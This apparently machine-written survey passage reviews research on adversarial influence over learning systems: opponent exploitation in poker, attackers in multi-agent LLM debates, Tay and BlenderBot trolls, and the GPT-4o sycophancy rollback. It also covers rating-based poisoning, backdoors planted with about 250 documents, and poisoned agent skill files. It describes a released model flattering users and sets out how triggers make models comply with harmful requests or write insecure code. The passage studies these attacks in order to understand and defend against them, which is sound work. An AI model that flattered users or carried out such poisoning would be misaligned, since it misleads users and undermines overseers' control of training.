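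Changing slowly is thus a good defence when the players' interests are directly opposed, but it may be a weakness when they partly overlap. An agent also can't avoid this weakness just by deciding sooner. Durmann and Kleber prove that if a learner sees only the reward for the action it took, the smallest gap in average reward that it can reliably act on shrinks no faster than about 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

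### Safe opponent exploitation

Poker programs face a version of this choice. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can play a Nash equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent but gains little from the opponent's mistakes. Or it can adapt to those mistakes, at the risk that the opponent made them on purpose. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines a compromise called safe opponent exploitation, in which a player tries to exploit weak play while still guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game on average.

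*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) relaxes this guarantee to allow expected losses up to a small limit. Its agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts its opponent's actions. It acts on a deviation only when a confidence interval, designed to stay valid under constant checking, puts an action's frequency more than 0.1 away from its equilibrium level. It then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows.

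To choose a reply, the agent solves a modified game in which the opponent follows this pattern with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. Against one opponent whose play deviated slightly in many situations, setting p = 0.5 gave the agent 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the risk of a full counter-strategy. Before using any new strategy, the agent calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it and rejects it if that amount exceeds the budget.

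This last check doesn't depend on the agent's model of its opponent. If an opponent has taught it a false pattern, the agent may choose a useless strategy, but not one whose potential loss exceeds the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, the method gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for enough evidence to switch completely. A simple mixture of equilibrium play and a full counter-strategy had a potential loss of 2.04 chips per hand, 13.6 times the budget.

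The budget applies to each hand, so losses can add up. At 0.15 chips per hand, a perfect opponent could win an average of 120 chips over 800 hands. In short matches of a larger version of Leduc, the agent often could not gather enough evidence to act. The check also requires known rules, players with strictly opposed interests, and a game small enough to calculate the worst case exactly.

In larger games, such as no-limit Texas hold'em, programs can only approximate an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee the worst-case payoff of the program's own approximate strategy instead of the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also bases its safety standard on the observation that a strategy may be exploitable even when it isn't designed to exploit an opponent.

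### Frozen trust in networks of agents

An agent's trust in others can also be slow to change. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that discuss multiple-choice questions while one of them, the attacker, argues for a wrong answer. The system's owner gives each agent a trust score and tells the others to rely on it. The study involves no reinforcement learning, and the models' weights stay fixed.

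In one defence, the owner asks ten warm-up questions with known answers, sets each agent's score to the square of its accuracy, and then freezes the scores. An agent with 80% accuracy gets a score of 0.64. This defence worked well against an attacker that always gave wrong answers. But an adaptive attacker could answer the warm-up questions correctly, earn a high score, and then argue for wrong answers. The researchers therefore also tested a version that updates the scores after a random 20% of later questions, so that the attacker cannot predict which answers will affect its score.

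The table shows how often the attacker turned an honest agent from a right answer to a wrong one on questions that all the honest agents would have answered correctly without an attacker.

| Model | No defence | Frozen trust, ordinary attacker | Frozen trust, adaptive attacker | Occasional updates, adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
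| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

With all five models, frozen trust made the adaptive attacker much more successful than it was with no defence. The attacker had built up a reputation that later evidence could not reduce, much as the opponent in Deng and colleagues' game built up totals that took 500 rounds to reverse. Updating the trust scores occasionally restored much of the protection, but only Ministral and Qwen ended up safer than with no trust scores.

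Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. The updates also depend on a continuing supply of questions whose answers the owner already knows and which the attacker can't recognise.

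## What happens in systems that learn from their users

The chatbot that learns from compliments and feigned anger is a made-up example, but users have influenced real chatbots released by Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's case shows that users don't have to be hostile to have this effect.

### Three public chatbots

Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual example of a chatbot that hostile users taught to misbehave, though the public record does not establish how much it learned. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) is mainly an apology. Durusau (2016), in *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*, quotes a passage in which Microsoft blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in the first 24 hours but does not identify the vulnerability they exploited. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a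 spokesperson blamed users who abused Tay's "commenting skills", and that Tay first parroted users and later produced offensive posts of its own.

Parroting requires no learning, because a chatbot with a fixed policy can repeat whatever people tell it to. Tay's later posts might have come from retraining, from a store of users' phrases or from the conversation so far. The attack on Tay may therefore have been poisoning, evasion or both.

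In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used conversations from the public release of Meta's BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

Ju and colleagues then tested how well a system can learn when many of its users are trolls. Their system was a supervised classifier that labeled messages as safe or toxic, so the test involved no reinforcement learning. It trained on 200 messages, about ten per user. Half of the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one part and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They could then discard individual messages,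 whole users or both.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean messages, which was 4% without trolls. "Gaslight" trolls send only toxic messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all safe.

| What the learner discards | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious messages from the rest | 12% | 28% |
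| Every false label (possible only in a test) | 8% | 5% |

Judging users as well as messages helps because one odd label may be an honest mistake, but eight odd labels out of ten probably aren't. Suppose the checking model is right 90% of the time, and the learner discards anyone whose labels differ from the model's on at least five of ten messages. It would discard about one honest user in 600 and miss about one troll in 40. In practice the checking model is less accurate, because it has learned from the trolls too.

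Gaslight trolls exploit that weakness. The data contain no correctly labelled examples of their kind of message, so the checking model has little basis for identifying their labels as wrong. Every filter either failed to help or made matters worse. Discarding suspicious users removed 63% of the false examples and no honest ones, but the error rate still rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the missing examples and the imbalance between safe and toxic labels.

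The BlenderBot conversations resemble this harder case, since users did not label their own messages and a learner would treat them all as acceptable. Ju and colleagues used a safety classifier trained on other data, and they found poor messages more reliably when they also considered the same user's other messages. They did not retrain a chatbot on the filtered conversations, so they could not tell whether the remaining errors would build up over repeated rounds.

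OpenAI's GPT-4o went wrong without any need for malicious users. The company released an update to the model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Because the ratings served as a reward, this was a failure of reinforcement learning in a released product.

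Changing the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to cause such a failure. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. A method with a corruption budget would not help, because the users are all sincere and the error comes from treating their immediate approval as the goal.

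Testing before the release did not prevent the mistake. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on tone and style. The company went ahead because users who tried the new version in comparison tests liked it. Those tests had the same flaw as the new reward, because both measured whether users were pleased at the time. Rolling back the update worked because the change was sudden and easy to notice, and because OpenAI still had an earlier version. The ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025), so the company was learning from users in batches and could test each one.

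### What one user can do with a rating button

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked how much a single ordinary user could change a language model by rating its replies. Their attacker can write requests and rate the replies, but cannot write the replies or interfere with training. The provider periodically retrains the model on the attacker's ratings and everyone else's.

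The attacker can reward a falsehood only if the model produces it. Hillel and colleagues' attacker therefore words requests so that the model gives the false reply about half the time, then approves that reply and rejects the true one. If the false reply appears with probability p, the attacker can approve it in a fraction p of attempts, and under a simple learning rule each approval raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. The average effect is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and is about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The attack succeeds if the model then repeats the falsehood in response to ordinary questions.

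In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples used to train Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, came from the attacker. Before the attack, the model chose a false description of an imaginary animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the target question. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model also learned to write code that skipped a security check, which it did in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who relied on that test would have missed the attack.

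The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a false fact in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them false, the model went back to what it had known before. With 10,000 examples, half of them false, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. Insecure code may have been easier to teach because the model already knew how to write it and only had to learn to prefer it.

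A reference-policy penalty was present throughout. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from individual ratings. For an approved reply y, it minimises

1 − σ( β · [ ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − z ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, π₀ is the model before training, z is the KL divergence from π₀ and β was 0.1. As the reply becomes more likely than it was under π₀, the pressure to raise its probability further gets weaker. With β = 0.1, however, it weakens very slowly. If z is left aside, the pressure falls by less than 2% as a reply goes from a probability of 5% to 65%. It falls by half only once the reply is about 45 million times as likely as before.

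Hillel and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They describe its results as comparable, but the model chose the false answer in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended ones. Both methods learn from a fixed set of rated replies instead of trying new ones during training, so the experiments don't show what PPO would have done with the same ratings. The researchers also assembled the attacker's examples themselves instead of attacking a live service.

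### Does honest data dilute false data?

One person's false ratings can influence a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. In a test by Hillel and colleagues using the financial news, a model trained on 100 false examples and 10,000 honest ones still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the model write gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.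 For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers then fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined the result, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. These experiments used ordinary pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

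This differs from Kloft and Laskov's result, in which an attacker's influence depends on its share of the data, because every honest point in their anomaly detector counteracts the attack. Honest text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it gives the model almost no evidence about how to respond to one. The attacker wrote a tiny share of all the text but nearly all the text that contains the trigger. Likewise, feedback from honest users who thank a chatbot for compliments directly counteracts feedback from people who pretend that compliments anger them, but it doesn't correct a lie about an obscure subject. A large volume of honest feedback therefore protects common behaviour much better than rare behaviour.

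Clean data can even make an attack stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning examples that do little on their own but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a model to answer in German, but a model trained only on the poisoned examples never did. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when only part of the data was poisoned and almost disappeared when all of it was.

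The paper explains this with a regression model. In a simple version, every poisoned example has two features, the task and the trigger, and the task is three times as prominent. Poisoned data alone can't determine which feature causes the unusual behaviour, and a learner that prefers small weights attributes 90% of it to the task and 10% to the trigger. When clean examples of the same task without the behaviour are added, the learner attributes nearly all of the behaviour to the trigger, which can then produce it in other tasks.

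The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated data weakened it but did not remove it. An operator who surrounds suspicious examples with similar honest ones may therefore help the attacker. However, this result applies to backdoors, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned examples.

Clean training after an attack is more promising. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that a backdoor can seem to disappear and then return. After they poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that included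 a trigger phrase. A second stage of training on clean preferences, with either DPO or PPO, reduced that rate almost to zero.

When the researchers also reversed 5% of the preferences used to train the reward model, the backdoor survived PPO. The same 5% had little effect on a model whose first stage was clean. Two attackers who each seem harmless when tested alone can therefore succeed together. The PPO experiments included a KL penalty, but it measured distance from the first-stage model, which already contained the backdoor.

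### Learning during deployment

An operator who trains on every reaction treats insults, polite thanks and useful corrections as equally good evidence. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method that splits each message into parts and sorts them into three groups before the model learns from them. SLIFT changes the model's default behaviour in response to corrections that any good answer would have to respect. It uses matters of taste, such as a request for an analogy, to train a second component that determines when to apply them. Everything else, including unrelated requests and unclear remarks, produces no update. In real conversations, about 38% of the parts fell into this last group.

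For corrections, SLIFT looks for a compromise between two predictions of the original, frozen model, one made with the correction in view and the other without it. It minimises

KL(π‖π_with) + λ · KL(π‖π_without),

whose exact solution is proportional to ( π_with · π_without^λ )^(1/(1 + λ)). Suppose the original model gives a certain answer 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time after reading a user's correction. With λ = 1, the new model gives it 50% of the time. Because the original model stays frozen, this works like a fixed reference policy.

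SLIFT raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 on a test of learning from simulated feedback. But the evaluation included no hostile users, and a plausible lie about a fact could look just like a genuine correction. SLIFT uses supervised learning and distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions, so it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies what happens when such learning continues for weeks or months. A small language model shops in a simulated store by day and trains each night on the attempts a judge accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge across 127 runs, most of them in the store. The table gives average test scores out of 100, which started at about 13.

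| Who chooses the attempts to learn from | After 14 days | At the end of longer runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that scores the user's reaction | 22.5 | Not tested |
| A separate model that first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

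When the model judged its own work, its score reached about 50 within a week and then fell. The first separate judge in the table failed for a different reason. Some simulated users politely thanked the model even though it had bought nothing, and the judge counted their thanks as approval. Three of the five runs collapsed after the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night and stopped completing purchases.

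Kongsilp allowed at most 40 training steps a night and trained only a small add-on to the model, but neither restriction prevented these collapses. In the longer runs, the judge that waited for a clear verdict kept most failures out of the training data, but accepted only about two attempts a day. Four of its five runs did well for two weeks and then declined, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

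A judge also cannot learn anything the user does not know. In a customer-service test, customers could not see the database that showed whether the agent had completed their request, so they sincerely thanked it for failures, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the larger of two models fell from a 23% success rate to 4%. Misplaced thanks may explain only part of this decline, since the model also fell to 13% when it learned only from real successes. Most of those successes came from one type of task, which may be why.

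These runs had no adversary, and the nightly training combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO rather than using reinforcement learning. Misplaced thanks still push the model in the same direction every night, much like the constant shift in Hu and Duan's theorem, which no update penalty can counteract. A hostile user could create that shift deliberately by praising bad work.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a prototype that uses reinforcement learning during deployment. The system stores recent conversations, trains on them in the background and loads the updated model without interrupting the service. In the test, a model had to follow a set of complex rules while an attacker model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting as the defending model improved. Without learning, the defending model followed the rules in 27%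 of cases. After 100 training scenarios, this rose to 49% with PPO and 75% with a method that also learns from written feedback. Putting examples from earlier conversations in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave 24%.

Learning helped here because an automatic checker supplied the rewards, so the attacker controlled what the model read but not how it was rewarded. If the attacker had also supplied the ratings, the same system could have learned to break the rules.

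Old data also caused problems for the prototype, which used PPO's clipped objective and could train on each conversation several times. For one algorithm, results improved as the permitted age of the data rose to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. At that limit, the policy that had produced the old conversations was too different from the current one, and clipping did not prevent the collapse.

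### Does freezing the weights end the problem?

If a model's weights are fixed, nobody can poison the model itself, but an agent may still store memories, notes or instructions that affect what it does later. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep a "skill", a text file of advice that the model reads before every task. After each batch of practice tasks, a language model looks at the failures and proposes edits to the file. The system keeps the edited file if the agent scores higher with it on separate validation tasks.

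The attacker contributes practice questions with false reference answers, as a contributor to a shared dataset could, but cannot access the model or the file. In a question-answering test, 30% of the 400 practice questions contained a trigger and a false answer. In all three runs, the system wrote the trigger into its skill as a rule. The agent then gave the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions that contained the trigger and to none of the 200 that did not. In one run, the poisoned skill scored 169 out of 200 on clean questions, compared with 171 for a skill learned from honest data.

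In that experiment, the rule got into the file even though all the validation tasks were clean. A rule that applies only when the trigger appears does not hurt performance on clean tasks, so it can enter the file alongside an edit that helps. In two of the three runs, it ended up in a part of the file that the routine edits never touch.

The attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where the agent had to make an extra change to a workbook. The system usually turned the attacker's exact instruction into vague general advice. When the researchers told it to preserve exact wording, it proposed the harmful rule in all three runs, but in two of them a limit on the number of edits removed the rule before it reached the file. This limit, which resembles an update limit, helped because the system ranked the harmful edit below others. It gave no protection in the third run, which had few enough edits to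 keep them all.

Koh and colleagues mention earlier attacks on agents' long-term memory, and one called SkillJack, whose effects persist after the operator deletes the poisoned records. Text files have the advantage over weights that people can read them. In the run the researchers tested, deleting the harmful rule ended the behaviour. None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning, because the language model stayed fixed.

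An agent can also drift within a single task. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that every step may look reasonable while the whole sequence departs from what the user asked for. If the agent has no lasting memory, this drift ends with the task or conversation. If it saves a summary for next time, the effect may carry over.

### Capping activations

One way to limit drift in conversation is to intervene in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in these activations that reflects how strongly a model is acting as its default assistant, as opposed to some other character. The intervention, activation capping, prevents the model from moving too far away from the assistant along that direction. If h is the list of activations at one layer and v is the direction, scaled to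 length 1, the cap replaces h with

h + max(0, τ − h·v) · v,

where h·v measures how assistant-like the activations are and τ is the lowest permitted value. If τ is 2 and a hostile conversation has pushed h·v down to 0.5, the cap adds 1.5 times v and restores it to 2. If h·v is already 3, nothing changes. Despite its name, the cap therefore sets a minimum.

The researchers set τ from 912,000 sample responses, some in the model's usual character and others in different roles. A quarter of the samples fell below τ. They had to apply the cap at several layers at once to get useful effects. The method is applied while the model runs and requires no reinforcement learning or other change to the weights.

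Like a fixed reference policy, the cap stays the same throughout a conversation, so a user cannot lower it by small steps. But it controls only one direction, so a model could repeat a false fact or write insecure code without triggering the cap if it behaved exactly like its usual assistant. The cap may also alter ordinary replies, because the average for the default assistant lies close to τ. If the assistant's responses vary evenly around that average, the cap adjusts about half of them at least slightly.

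The right minimum also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that values of τ chosen for English do not transfer to other languages. The cap changes replies that had nothing wrong with them in languages where the assistant's normal state lies below the English minimum, and a conversation can drift some way before the cap takes effect in languages where that state lies well above it.
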